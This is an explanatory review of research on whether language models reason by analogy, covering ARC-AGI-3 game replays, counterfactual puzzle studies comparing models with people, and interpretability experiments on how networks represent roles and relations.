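1. The game has two characters and two target outlines. Opus recognized this layout quickly.
2. It formed the theory that a click teleports the active character. This was wrong, but the first level was forgiving, and Opus completed it in 37 actions.
3. The second level required matching shapes and pushing things, which the theory didn't cover.
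4. Opus adapted the theory into "click each target to fill it" and kept acting on it. It never recovered, and scored 2.04 percent on the game.

The success on the first level made things worse, because it looked like evidence for the theory. Opus had never tested its assumption about what the click did. When the second level didn't fit, it kept its idea of the click and changed the goal to match.

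GPT-5.5 had the opposite problem in ar25, a game about mirrored movement. It correctly noticed the mirror effect but never committed to it, and kept considering whether the game was like Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi. Opus committed to the mirror by step 4 and cleared the first level. In the second level it discovered that the player can move the mirror's axis, but only at step 227. It then invented rules about punching holes, and scored 0.15 percent on the game. Half of the ten people who tried ar25 solved it.

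The models acted on false analogies in these replays, but it is unclear how much of their low scores this explains. ARC Prize doesn't report how many of the 160 replays contained a false analogy. The most common failure was that a model learned what an action did but not what it was for. In cd82, for instance, Opus had learned by step 6 how to turn a container and dip it in paint, but it never worked out that it should use these actions to copy a picture in the corner.

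ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each game, had the coding agents Codex and Claude Code compare the models' reasoning with it, and had a person check the findings. GPT-5.5's scored runs didn't return any reasoning, so its reasoning came from separate runs designed to make it explain how it was interpreting the game. Asking for an interpretation could encourage a model to mention familiar games.

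### GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026, scores were much higher. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the new model scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. This is the score to compare with the earlier ones. In a second setup, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, Astra's best score was 99.9 percent. At maximum effort in that setup, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

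So the earlier failures weren't a fixed limit of language models. Astra also took few actions. Trying out Tetris, then Frogger, then Pong uses up actions on each, so Astra can't have acted on many false analogies for long. But it may have considered and rejected some in its hidden reasoning, which a replay wouldn't show.

Astra's notes on a game called s5i5 give some idea of how it worked. It used shorthand to record the lengths of colored mechanisms, the coordinates of the controls that changed them, and the order in which to use those controls. The notes describe the game by its own parts and rules, with no mention of another game.

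In a separate test where Astra could write and run code, it played tu93, a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols. It began with a maze-solving program, then added rules for combat and patrols, which ordinary mazes lack. It also wrote a program that checked its predictions against what happened. This looks like a good use of a familiar source. However, tu93 does resemble a maze, so the example doesn't show what Astra would do with a misleading resemblance.

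Preserving the reasoning helped most at the low effort setting, where it raised Astra's score from 17.5 to 98 percent. A model that has only its notes may retry an idea because it no longer has its reason for rejecting it. It could equally be missing an unfinished plan or a rule it had already worked out, and we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

They also don't show how Astra avoided the earlier models' false analogies. It might think of fewer misleading sources, test them sooner, or work out the rules without drawing on another game. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. A player can often check a guess within a few moves, which is rarely possible with a theory of heat.

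## Whether language models follow relations or familiar surfaces

A language model that treats a new game as Breakout has made the wrong mapping because the game looks familiar. Researchers can test for the same weakness with a *counterfactual task*, a familiar analogy puzzle with one convention changed. The relations stay the same, so a solver that maps them should do about as well as before, while one that relies on similar puzzles in its training data should do worse.

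This works only if the change doesn't make the puzzle harder for some other reason, so researchers also give both versions to people. Damian Hodel and Jevin West, who tried this early on with GPT-3, explain in *Response* that they used people's scores only to confirm that their puzzles were valid. Later studies also treat those scores as a standard for the models to meet.

### One puzzle in two alphabets

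Here is a letter-string puzzle in the normal alphabet:

```
alphabet:  abcdefghijklmnopqrstuvwxyz
source:    a b c d   changes to   a b c e
target:    q r s t   changes to   ?
```

The last letter changes to its successor, so the answer is q r s u. In the next version, b and u have traded places:

```
alphabet:  aucdefghijklmnopqrstbvwxyz
source:    a u c d   changes to   a u c e
target:    q r s t   changes to   ?
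```

The mapping still pairs the first letter with the first and the last with the last, and the rule is still "replace the last letter by its successor". But b now comes after t, so the answer is q r s b. Someone who answers q r s u has found the right rule but applied it to the usual alphabet.

Webb and colleagues had found that GPT-3 beat college students on letter-string puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell (2025) tested how robust that result was in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They made 28 reordered alphabets, with between 2 and 20 letters out of place, and several more made of symbols. They tested the version of GPT-3 that Webb and colleagues had used, the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and about 260 people. Every puzzle came with its alphabet written out.

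The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over all the alphabets. The extra changes include reversing the target and doubling its letters.

| Extra changes to the target | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 49 | 35 | 45 |
| One | 36 | 33 | 18 | 27 |
| Two | 32 | 19 | 13 | 22 |
| Three | 26 | 16 | 8 | 20 |

The simple puzzles in the first row matter most. People did about equally well on them with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet became stranger and did worst with symbols. The harder puzzles are less informative, because both people and models did badly on them even in the normal alphabet. People's scores also dropped a lot when a puzzle combined symbols with one extra change.

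### Moving the blank

Lewis and Mitchell also changed the digit puzzles that Webb and colleagues had modeled on Raven's matrices. In one version they replaced the digits with symbols. In the other they moved the blank, which had always been in the bottom right corner. If the rows are 6 6 6, 9 9 9, and 8 _ 8, the missing digit is still 8, and the same rule finds it.

| Percent correct | Original | Blank moved | Symbols |
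|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72 | 77 | 70 |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 81 | 48 | 79 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 81 | 48 | 79 |

The models beat people on the original puzzles but fell far behind them when the blank was moved. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected the models' performance, so they weren't just reproducing familiar runs of digits. They seem to have needed the blank to come last. One guess is that a model trained to continue text can treat the original puzzle as text to continue, but can't do this when the blank is in the middle. Lewis and Mitchell didn't test that explanation, but they did check that GPT-4 understood the new format by asking it where the blank was. It answered correctly all nine times.

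### The mule and the record store

The third test used 18 story problems. In one, Julius the mule suspects that some pears are rotten and decides to get some to find out, but he can't reach them and is disappointed. The solver has to choose the better analogy from two stories about Cindy. In the first, Cindy suspects that some records are bad and decides to buy them to find out, but she can't afford them and is disappointed. In the second, she wants the records, can't afford them, and decides that they are probably boring anyway. The first is better because Cindy, like Julius, makes the attempt out of curiosity.

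GPT-4 (June 2023) chose correctly all 18 times when the better match came first, but only 13 of 18 times when it came second. People got 78 percent right in either order. GPT-4 scored 86 percent overall, higher than people did, so it wasn't guessing. But the order of the candidates doesn't change how well two stories match, so something other than a mapping must have affected its choices.

Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the correct story, unlike the wrong one, often follows the source almost sentence by sentence. When they rewrote the correct stories to remove this clue, GPT-4 fell from 31 correct answers out of 36 to 26, and people fell from 78 to 70 percent. The parallel sentences probably help both people and GPT-4, though a difference of five answers is weak evidence about GPT-4.

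### Is it only counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, published in final form in 2025. They argue that a reordered alphabet adds a second task to the puzzle. The solver has to count to work out where letters stand in an unfamiliar list, and language models are known to be bad at counting.

Researchers tested a January 2024 version of GPT-4 on puzzles in a completely shuffled alphabet, and it got 21.7 percent right. When it could write and run code, it did about as well as the 196 people they tested. When it could run code but was told not to, it got 22.5 percent, so the improvement came from using code. Reasoning step by step without code also helped, but not enough to match people.

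Here is one of the puzzles:

```
alphabet:  xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse
source:    q a h v   changes to   q a h m
target:    k w b f   changes to   ?
```

Nobody had told GPT-4 to convert letters to positions, but it wrote a short program to look up each letter's position. The letter v is 16th and m is 18th, so the last letter moves two places. The letter two places after f is t, which gives k w b t.

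The strongest evidence for the counting explanation comes from ten puzzles that the model mostly failed even when it could use code. Webb and colleagues report that in nine of them, it didn't use code to measure the gap between letters in the source, treated the gap as one place when it was two, and got the answer wrong. In the tenth, it measured the gap and got the answer right.

Lewis and Mitchell reject the argument. They say that solving such a puzzle requires knowing only what "next" and "previous" mean in the alphabet provided, not that v is the 16th letter. In their view, counting positions also defeats the purpose of letter strings, which is to study analogy-making in general without arithmetic about the alphabet. They had also checked whether the models could find neighboring letters. For letters that had moved, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter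 97 percent of the time.

That check covers only half of what the puzzle requires, because the solver has to discover a rule before applying it. Here, that means working out how far apart two letters are. When Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 to do this for letters up to two places apart, it got 10.8 percent right. Difficulty with counting is therefore a good explanation of the trouble with reordered alphabets, but it doesn't fully excuse the model. The analogy depends on the relation "comes right after", and a solver has to detect a relation before it can map it.

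Webb and colleagues concede that the code turns a strange problem into a more familiar one, but point out that people do the same when they use an analogy. This is a fair point, and it makes solving the problem with code look less like cheating.

Webb and colleagues' reply doesn't extend to Lewis and Mitchell's other results. Filling a blank in the middle of a matrix takes no more counting than filling one at the end, and choosing between two stories requires no counting. Webb and colleagues didn't try the symbol alphabets with code, although looking up positions should work just as well there.

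### Children, Greek letters and symbols

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, used puzzles easy enough for children aged seven to nine. Each child, adult and model solved five puzzles in the Latin alphabet, then the corresponding five in Greek letters and in a made-up list of symbols. The first puzzle looked like this:

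```
Latin:     a b  changes to  a c     g h  changes to  ?

symbols:   * @  changes to  * %     ~ $  changes to  ?
           (the list is  * @ % ! ^ # ~ $ { ? = : )
```

The answers are g i and ~ {. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. All four models are from 2024.

| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
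| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

Three of the four models started ahead of the children, but all four finished well behind them. The symbols probably didn't make the puzzles harder in general, since the children did slightly better with them.

Stevenson and colleagues separately asked the models which item came one or two places before or after a given one. Llama did badly on this with symbols, so its low analogy score may also come from trouble counting along the list. Counting is a less likely explanation for Claude, which answered about equally well in all three alphabets even though its analogy score fell from 68 to 46 percent. It can't be ruled out, though, because this check also didn't test whether the models could measure the distance between two given items.

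The errors are better evidence of surface matching. If a b changes to a c c, then g h should change to g i i. The models sometimes answered g c c, which copies letters from the source instead of applying the relation. This error made up 21 percent of Gemma's answers, 13 percent of GPT-4o's and 5 percent of Claude's. Neither the children nor the adults made it.

The models also did worse with "previous" than with "next", perhaps because they learn by predicting what comes next. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes the same difference in small open models, which largely solve "next letter" puzzles after two examples but still struggle with "previous letter". People, too, did worst on the puzzle with a previous letter, though that puzzle also had doubled letters.

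The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models. Stevenson and colleagues limited each answer to ten tokens (short pieces of text), which left no room to work anything out in writing, while a child could run a finger along the list. The results therefore show roughly what these models could do when they had to answer immediately.

### Squares, ovals and fireplaces

In the letter puzzles, both sides of the analogy consist of symbols. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, paired words with symbols instead:

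```
square     =>  C C C
rectangle  =>  c c c
circle     =>  C C
oval       =>  ?
```

A rectangle is a stretched square and an oval is a stretched circle, so the answer is c c. On puzzles like this, GPT-4 (March 2023), Claude 3 Opus (2024) and Llama 3.1 405B (2024) did not do significantly worse than Brown University students, most of them undergraduates.

Musker and colleagues then altered the puzzles in several ways. Adding an irrelevant row, such as "pillow => A P", lowered scores by about 25 percentage points for both people and models. Reordering the rows made no difference to people but lowered the scores of all three models.

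People and the models differed most when the words were unrelated, as in banana, fireplace, bean and plug, even though the symbols alone were enough to solve the puzzle. With no words, people and GPT-4 got about 90 percent right and Claude about 80. With unrelated words, people scored about 15 points lower than on the standard puzzles, while Claude scored about 50 points lower and GPT-4 about 60. People apparently noticed that the words were useless and ignored them.

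The models may have failed because they searched for a relation between words that had none. This differs from matching by appearance, which the counterfactual tasks were meant to detect. People can be misled in a similar way. When only the last word was out of place, with "lime" instead of "oval", their scores fell by about 50 points compared with the version without words. Only eight people tried the version with unrelated words, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

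In a second experiment, the symbols depended on what the words meant:

```
horse    =>  * * * *
ant      =>  ! ! ! ! ! !
chicken  =>  ! !
dog      =>  * * * *
human    =>  ?
```

Each symbol stands for one leg, with asterisks for mammals and exclamation marks for all other animals, so a human is two asterisks. The solver isn't told that legs matter and has to pick them out from everything it knows about horses, including what they eat and where they live. Chalmers and colleagues accused analogy programs of leaving this step to their programmers. Copycat can redescribe strings of letters, but it has no concepts of animals such as horses.

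Claude 3 Opus did about as well as people on all four versions of this task. GPT-4 got about 70 percent right, compared with 40 percent for people, when the symbols depended on two categories, such as a relative's sex and generation. It got only 20 to 30 percent right when the number of symbols represented a quantity, such as how many legs an animal has. GPT-4 often couldn't produce the right number of characters even when no analogy was involved, so this low score supports Webb and colleagues' point about counting. The effects of reordered rows and unrelated words don't support it, since neither change adds any counting.

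### When the wrong story looks right

A more direct test is to make relations and surfaces point to different answers. *ARN* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) does this with about 1,100 sets of stories, the same ones YARN later had trouble with. The solver reads one story and picks which of two others illustrates the same proverb, such as "no pain, no gain". Whether the characters, places and actions resemble those in the first story varies separately for the right answer and the wrong one. In the hardest combination, only the wrong answer resembles the first story in these ways.

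Models could mostly recognize the analogous story when it resembled the original. When it didn't, GPT-4 (2023) scored below the 50% expected from guessing unless it was given solved examples first. It was probably choosing the wrong story because that one resembled the original. Solved examples and step-by-step reasoning helped, but the best model still scored only halfway between chance and the human score.

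In the YARN study, reasoning helped Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, only when the right story resembled the original. ARN tests a solver's grasp of a story's point more than its ability to map the parts.

### Right answers from other rules

All these tests count wrong answers, but a model can also reach a right answer through a surface feature. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, checked for this by asking models to state the rule behind each answer. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside" and "above". The solver sees a few colored grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. People saw the grids as pictures, while the models got them as text with a number for each color.

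Judged by accuracy alone, OpenAI's o3 (2025) did at least as well as people, solving 77 percent of the puzzles compared with their 73 percent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) solved 66 percent and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) solved 60 percent.

The models' rules look less impressive. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, but Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by color number, and remove the first two. This fit all the examples only by coincidence, and it gave the wrong result on the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer is whichever color is in the middle. Claude looked for the colors that appeared least often, sorted them by number, and took the second smallest, which happened to be the right answer.

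When the models could use code, about 27 percent of o3's and Gemini's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 19 percent of Claude's and 7 percent of people's. A model may not have used the rule it stated, but Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule and the grid agreed in over 90 percent of the cases they examined.

The gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks. Beger and colleagues couldn't classify about 19 percent of the rules people gave for their correct answers. If all of those were unintended, people's share of unintended rules would rise to about 26 percent, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true figure could well be higher than 7 percent. The number codes also let models sort colors by number, which wouldn't occur to anyone looking at a picture. Nobody has tested whether people would do the same if given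 the numbers.

With pictures, by contrast, o3 stated the intended rule for 40 percent of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29 percent, even when it could run code. It sometimes understood the change but failed to draw the result. A test that counted only correct grids would therefore overestimate o3's grasp of the concepts in text puzzles and underestimate it in picture puzzles.

### Which failures have later models overcome?

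Some of these failures are out of date. By early 2024, GPT-4 could solve most puzzles in a shuffled alphabet if it could run code. Claude 3 Opus did as well as people on the leg-counting puzzles that GPT-4 had failed a year earlier. On ConceptARC in text form, o3 scored higher than people, while models that don't reason at length before answering, such as GPT-4o, scored much lower than the reasoning models.

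The scores for other failures come from older models. Lewis and Mitchell tested the moved blank and the order of the stories on GPT-4 from June 2023, and two slightly later versions did no better. Stevenson's symbols and Musker's unrelated words caused problems for models from 2023 and 2024. None of these models had been trained to reason at length before answering. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) reports that nobody had systematically tested systems as recent as GPT-5.2 on analogy and metaphor.

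Two swapped letters probably no longer confuse the best current models, given how well GPT-6 Astra plays games it has never seen. It's harder to guess whether the order of the stories still affects their answers, because more reasoning may not remove a bias toward the first option.

The closest thing to a retest on models from 2026 is a larger version of ConceptARC. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles about the same concepts, each with ten test grids instead of three. They tested open models, which anyone can download. Qwen3.5-27B (2026) did best, getting 63 percent of the grids right, followed by Gemma 4 31B (2026) with 58 percent.

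Every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles. If a model either applied the right rule correctly to all ten grids or got them all wrong, a score of 63 percent would mean all ten were right on about 63 percent of the puzzles. If it had an independent 63 percent chance of getting each grid right, it would get all ten right only about 1 percent of the time. The real figure is in between. The models may have found rules that work for only some grids, like Gemini's sorting rule. They may also have had the right rule but made mistakes applying it, since one wrong cell makes a grid wrong.

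Qwen's scores varied a lot by concept. It scored 83 percent on puzzles about centers, but only 36 percent on "same or different" and 33 percent on counting. So counting was still a weakness in at least some models from 2026. Mondorf and colleagues didn't test people or the strongest commercial models, and those models may do much better.

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested language models, including some leading commercial ones, on riddles that depend on a trick and on versions changed so that the plain answer was correct. The changed riddles have the same logic as a counterfactual analogy task, with a familiar surface and different content, though they don't test analogy itself. Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) got 99 percent of the original riddles right and 30 percent of the changed ones. GPT-4.1 (2025) fell from 94 to 47 percent, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) fell only from 81 to 62. On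 the changed riddles, Opus still reasoned as if there were a trick 78 percent of the time. All the other models except Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) also did this on a substantial share of the changed riddles, so the mistake is common but not inevitable.

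## What happens inside a network that solves analogies

Some researchers look inside the network because a language model's answers alone can't show whether it maps relations. A model can answer correctly by using a shortcut, or incorrectly because it has trouble counting.

Researchers mostly use two methods to study what happens inside a network. One is *probing*, which means recording the vectors that a language model computes for each piece of text and training a simple classifier to recover some fact from them. For example, one could record the vector at "Fluffy" in many sentences and train a classifier to tell whether Fluffy is chasing or being chased. If the classifier works on new sentences, the vector contains that information, although the network may never use it.

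*Patching* tests whether a network uses a particular part of its internal activity to produce an answer. Researchers copy that activity from one run into another, or from one place in the text to another, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the network uses the copied activity, but possibly for a reason other than the one being tested. A good experiment therefore compares two texts that differ in only one respect.

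Both methods require access to the network's internal numbers, so outside researchers can use them only on open models. The largest model examined this way in the studies below has 70 billion parameters and dates from 2024. Nobody has published this kind of evidence about how GPT-6 Astra or its rivals make analogies.

### The same word in two roles

The best evidence that a language model can separate a role from whatever fills it comes from Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used puzzles made of random pieces of text:

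```
iac    ilege   iac
ptest  yi      ptest
ks     ixe     ?
```

Under the ABA rule, the third item repeats the first, so the answer is ks. Under the other rule, ABB, the third item repeats the second, and the answer would be ixe. The items have no meaningful connection to each other, so associations from the training data don't help. Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, got 95 percent of these puzzles right.

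Each layer of such a model contains many *attention heads*, units that move information from some positions in the text to others. Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of head solve the puzzle in turn:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the items within a row. The third item in the first row matches the first, so they mark it as an A, whatever the item is.
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* use the marks in the finished rows to predict that the next item will also be an A.
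3. In later layers, *retrieval heads* find the item in the last row that is marked A, which is ks, and pass it on as the answer.

To test the first two steps, they needed activity that differed in role but not in content. They got it from pairs of puzzles like this:

```
run 1:   iac ilege iac     ptest yi ptest     ks ixe ?
run 2:   ilege iac iac     yi ptest ptest     ixe ks ?
```

The answer in both runs is ks, but it repeats the first item of the row in run 1 and the second in run 2. If we copy activity from run 2 into run 1, the answer should stay the same if that activity represents only the item ks. If it represents the rule "repeat the second item", the answer should shift toward ixe, which is wrong in both runs. Yang and colleagues found this shift where they had predicted it, first in early layers at the end of each finished row and then in middle layers at the end of the text.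 A second test, which kept the rule the same and swapped the last two items, identified the retrieval heads in later layers.

They also disabled the heads with the strongest effects, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero as they did so. When they disabled the weakest heads in the same layers instead, they had to disable almost all of them to get the same drop.

Symbolic induction heads seem to be distinct from the simpler *induction heads* known in language models, which copy by finding an earlier occurrence of the current item and predicting whatever came after it. A head's score as an ordinary induction head was almost unrelated to its score as a symbolic one (a correlation of 0.13).

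This resembles role binding in LISA, which keeps the lover and the beloved apart by firing them at different times. Yang and colleagues assume that a language model binds roles to items by adding a vector for the role to the vector for the item. However, the roles aren't perfectly abstract, since the outputs of the first two kinds of head also retained some information about the particular items. This might help explain why models reason better about some content than other content.

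The main puzzle also involves only one relation, sameness, and two roles, far fewer than SME needs to map water onto heat. Yang and colleagues extended the tests to letter strings and verbal analogies, and to 13 open models. They found good evidence for the three kinds of head in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, all from 2024, and less clear evidence in GPT-2, from 2019.

### The same score from different mechanisms

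Experiments with small networks trained from scratch show that a score can reveal little about how a network solves a puzzle. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks on ABA and ABB puzzles. The networks had roughly 90 million parameters and the same design as the smallest GPT-2. In some training sets, any item could appear as either A or B. In others, some or all items were each limited to one of those roles.

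Li and Webb then swapped the network's representation of the rule. At the third item of the worked example, they subtracted the average activity for one rule and added the average for the other. The *flip rate* is the share of puzzles on which the network then gives the answer the opposite rule requires.

All the networks solved nearly every puzzle that resembled their training puzzles. But the flip rate was 98 percent for networks trained on items that could play either role, and close to zero for those trained on items with fixed roles. The fixed-role networks had apparently learned which items were As and which were Bs, and had no general representation of the rule that could be swapped. When Li and Webb reversed the items' roles, fixed-role networks trained on a vocabulary of 100 items failed, but those trained on 10,000 items succeeded, presumably because learning the rule had become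 easier than learning every item's role.

The number of rules in the training data also mattered. With 100 items and two rules, the flip rate was 5 percent by the time the network had learned the task. With ten rules, it was 95 percent. Some networks trained on data with little variety did eventually develop the general mechanism, long after their scores had stopped improving.

The design of the network mattered much less. A plain network without attention also reached a flip rate of 100 percent. Webb and colleagues had suggested that attention might work like a matcher. It may still help, and it sped up learning here, but Li and Webb show that a network can represent a role without it. However, their networks developed only the first of the three kinds of head and applied the rule differently from the large models.

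### Jane Austen and the word "as"

Most analogies depend on relations more specific than sameness. In *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025), Lee, Song and colleagues studied questions like "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They dropped a question if the model couldn't identify each book's author. They also dropped it if the model could answer without seeing "Jane Austen", because then it didn't need the analogy.

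They first blocked the end of the text from reading earlier positions. Blocking access to *Persuasion* made little difference, but blocking access to "Jane Austen" or *1984* mattered, mainly in the middle and upper layers. Information about the first pair therefore seems to collect at its second member, "Jane Austen".

To find out what that information was, the researchers copied a vector into a separate prompt designed to make the model describe it. The prompt gave examples such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of" and ended with "*Persuasion* is to", followed by the copied vector for Jane Austen. If the model continued with "author of", they counted the relation as present. They could recover facts about the individual people and works about equally well whether or not the model had solved the analogy, but they recovered the relation much less often when it had failed.

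The method probably overstates how much the vectors contain. Because the describing text includes *Persuasion*, the model could infer "author of" from the title and a vector for Jane Austen. For *1984*, the text also named George Orwell.

Lee and colleagues then tried to repair the wrong answers. They first replaced the opening pair with a pair that had the same relation, from an analogy the model had solved. If the answer was still wrong, they copied the vector from the second member of the pair to the word "as", which links the two halves. The table shows how many wrong answers each step corrected.

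| Model | Corrected by a new first pair | Corrected by patching, out of the rest | Corrected in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B (2023) | 32.3% | 25.9% | 49.8% |
| Gemma 7B (2024) | 38.4% | 38.1% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B (2024) | 35.6% | 30.5% | 55.3% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that when models fail, they either don't extract the relation or extract it but don't apply it to the second pair. They contrast this with people, who usually find it easy to apply a relation once they have it.

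The patching results are a best case, because Lee and colleagues tried copying from each layer to every other layer and reported the combination that helped most. They also tested only three relations (authors, composers and official languages). The copied vector may have supplied something simpler than a relation. In all three, the answer is the same type of thing as the second word, so a vector for Jane Austen could just make the model more likely to name a writer, and the writer most closely associated with *1984* is Orwell. A better test would use two relations that lead to the same type of answer, such as a book's author and that author's spouse.

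### Matching two stories word by word

For stories, Lee and colleagues measured something closer to alignment. Each question had a source story, an analogous story with different content, and a distractor that shared similar nouns with the source. Their *Mutual Alignment Score* compares the source with one of the other stories inside the network, token by token. Two tokens are a mutual best match if each is the other's most similar token in the other story, judging by the angle between their vectors. The score is:

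```
number of mutual best matches / number of tokens in the shorter story
```

Suppose that the source contains only the tokens "water", "house" and "tap", that the other story contains only "air", "lungs" and "breath", and that the similarities in one layer are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | air | lungs | breath |
|---|---|---|---|
| **water** | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| **house** | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
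| **tap** | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Water and air are each other's best match, and so are house and lungs. The tap is most similar to air, but air is more similar to water, so the tap has no match. The score is 2/3. The network matched water with air and house with lungs in a real example.

For both successes and failures, Lee and colleagues plot only the analogous story's score minus the distractor's at each layer. They counted an answer as a success only if the model chose correctly with the options in both orders, which Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (2024) did on 197 of 360 questions. In these, the difference was positive in every layer and largest in the middle ones. In the 163 failures, it was negative in most layers and only slightly positive in the middle ones, so when the model chose the wrong story, its vectors usually lined up better with that story too.

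This resembles the alignment that SME performs partly because of how the measure is defined. The formula counts only mutual matches, so each token gets at most one partner, although the network itself could relate both the tap and the water to the air. The formula also scores each pair separately, regardless of whether the matched words take part in matching relations. Lee and colleagues didn't alter the alignment to see whether the choice changed, so the alignment may accompany a good choice without causing it.

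They also trained a probe to tell analogous pairs of stories from distractor pairs. It was right 82.9 percent of the time on average in layers 20 to 30, compared with 50 percent for guessing. However, the distractors were chosen for their similar nouns, so a probe could do well just by detecting which pairs share less vocabulary. A surface matcher would instead favor the pairs that share more, but the probe's accuracy still isn't evidence that the network maps one story onto the other.

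### Does a network contain more than it can report?

If probes recover an analogy that the model gets wrong when asked, the model would have the information but fail to use it. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) compared probing with prompting on two tasks. One was to find the ARN stories that illustrate the same proverb as a given story. The other was to find the phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons that are parallel to a given phrase, as in "health might be wounded, life might die".

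In both tasks, a probe or a model ranks the candidates. *Mean average precision* measures how near the top the right ones are, and a perfect ranking scores 1. If two right answers rank first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the fourth, which averages 0.75.

| Method | Proverb stories | Parallel phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.2 1B (2024) | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, asked directly | 0.35 | 0.18 |
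| GPT-5.2 (2025), asked directly | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), asked directly | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Distance between phrases, no network | not tested | 0.98 |

On the phrases, the probe did about five times as well as the model it was probing. McGovern and colleagues take this to mean that the network encodes the parallels but can't use them when asked. But the last row suggests a simpler explanation, because distance alone identifies parallel phrases almost perfectly. They are usually close together in a sermon, and the probe worked on vectors taken from the whole sermon, which reflect where each phrase is. When McGovern and colleagues questioned the model, they shuffled the candidates to remove that clue, so the probe and the model were not doing quite the same task.

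On the stories, which are the better test of analogy, probing Llama 3.2 1B recovered little more than prompting it did. When prompted, the model ranked a right story above a wrong one 49 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. An 8-billion-parameter Llama did no better when prompted. So these small models don't seem to have contained information about the story analogies that was missing from their answers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did far better, but they are closed models, so McGovern and colleagues couldn't probe them to find out how.

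### Watching analogy appear during training

In a large language model it is hard to know what the network had to learn, because nobody can list everything in its training data. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, built a small artificial world instead. It has two groups of entities with the same pattern of relations. With names in place of their abstract symbols, part of it might look like this:

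```
first group:     Ann  r17  Bob       Bob  r52  Cat
second group:    Xia  r17  Yan       Yan  r52  Zoe
counterparts:    Ann  f  Xia         Bob  f  Yan         Cat  f  ?
```

The symbols r17 and r52 stand for relations, and f means "corresponds to". Cat's counterpart is Zoe, because Zoe has the same place in the second group as Cat has in the first. The network also has to combine relations, so given Ann, r17 and r52, it should output Cat.

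Each group had ten entities by default, with a relation from every entity to every other. Minegishi and colleagues held back a tenth of the combinations and a tenth of the counterparts for testing, and trained a network with one layer and one attention head on the rest. The network first memorized the training facts, then learned to combine relations, and only later identified the held-out counterparts.

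They propose that it does this in two steps. During training, the vectors for the two groups gradually arrange themselves into similar shapes, with Ann located relative to Bob and Cat roughly as Xia is relative to Yan and Zoe. Attention then brings the vector for Cat to the position of f, where the network adds the two:

Zoe ≈ Cat + f

This is the same parallelogram as in word vectors, except that f is a learned symbol rather than the difference between two other words. As the network's answers improved, the step from each entity to its counterpart became closer to parallel with f.

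To track the first step, they measured the *Dirichlet energy*, the sum of the squared distances between counterparts. It fell before the network began to solve the analogies. But low energy shows only that counterparts are close together. If every counterpart were three units to the right of its partner, the two shapes would match perfectly, but the energy would still be high. The parallel steps are therefore more direct evidence for the proposed mechanism.

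Analogy was much more fragile than combining relations. It failed to appear, or became unreliable, under several conditions:

- There were only 100 kinds of relation instead of 10,000. With 1,000, the network learned to find counterparts and later lost the ability.
- Minegishi and colleagues held back 90 percent of the counterparts.
- Many of the relations within each group were missing from the training data.
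- Training penalized large weights too heavily, although a mild penalty helped.
- The vectors were too short. Networks with 64 numbers per vector almost never succeeded, while 128 or 256 usually worked better than 512.

Deeper networks also did worse at first, but adjusting the learning rate fixed that, so it wasn't a limit on what they could learn.

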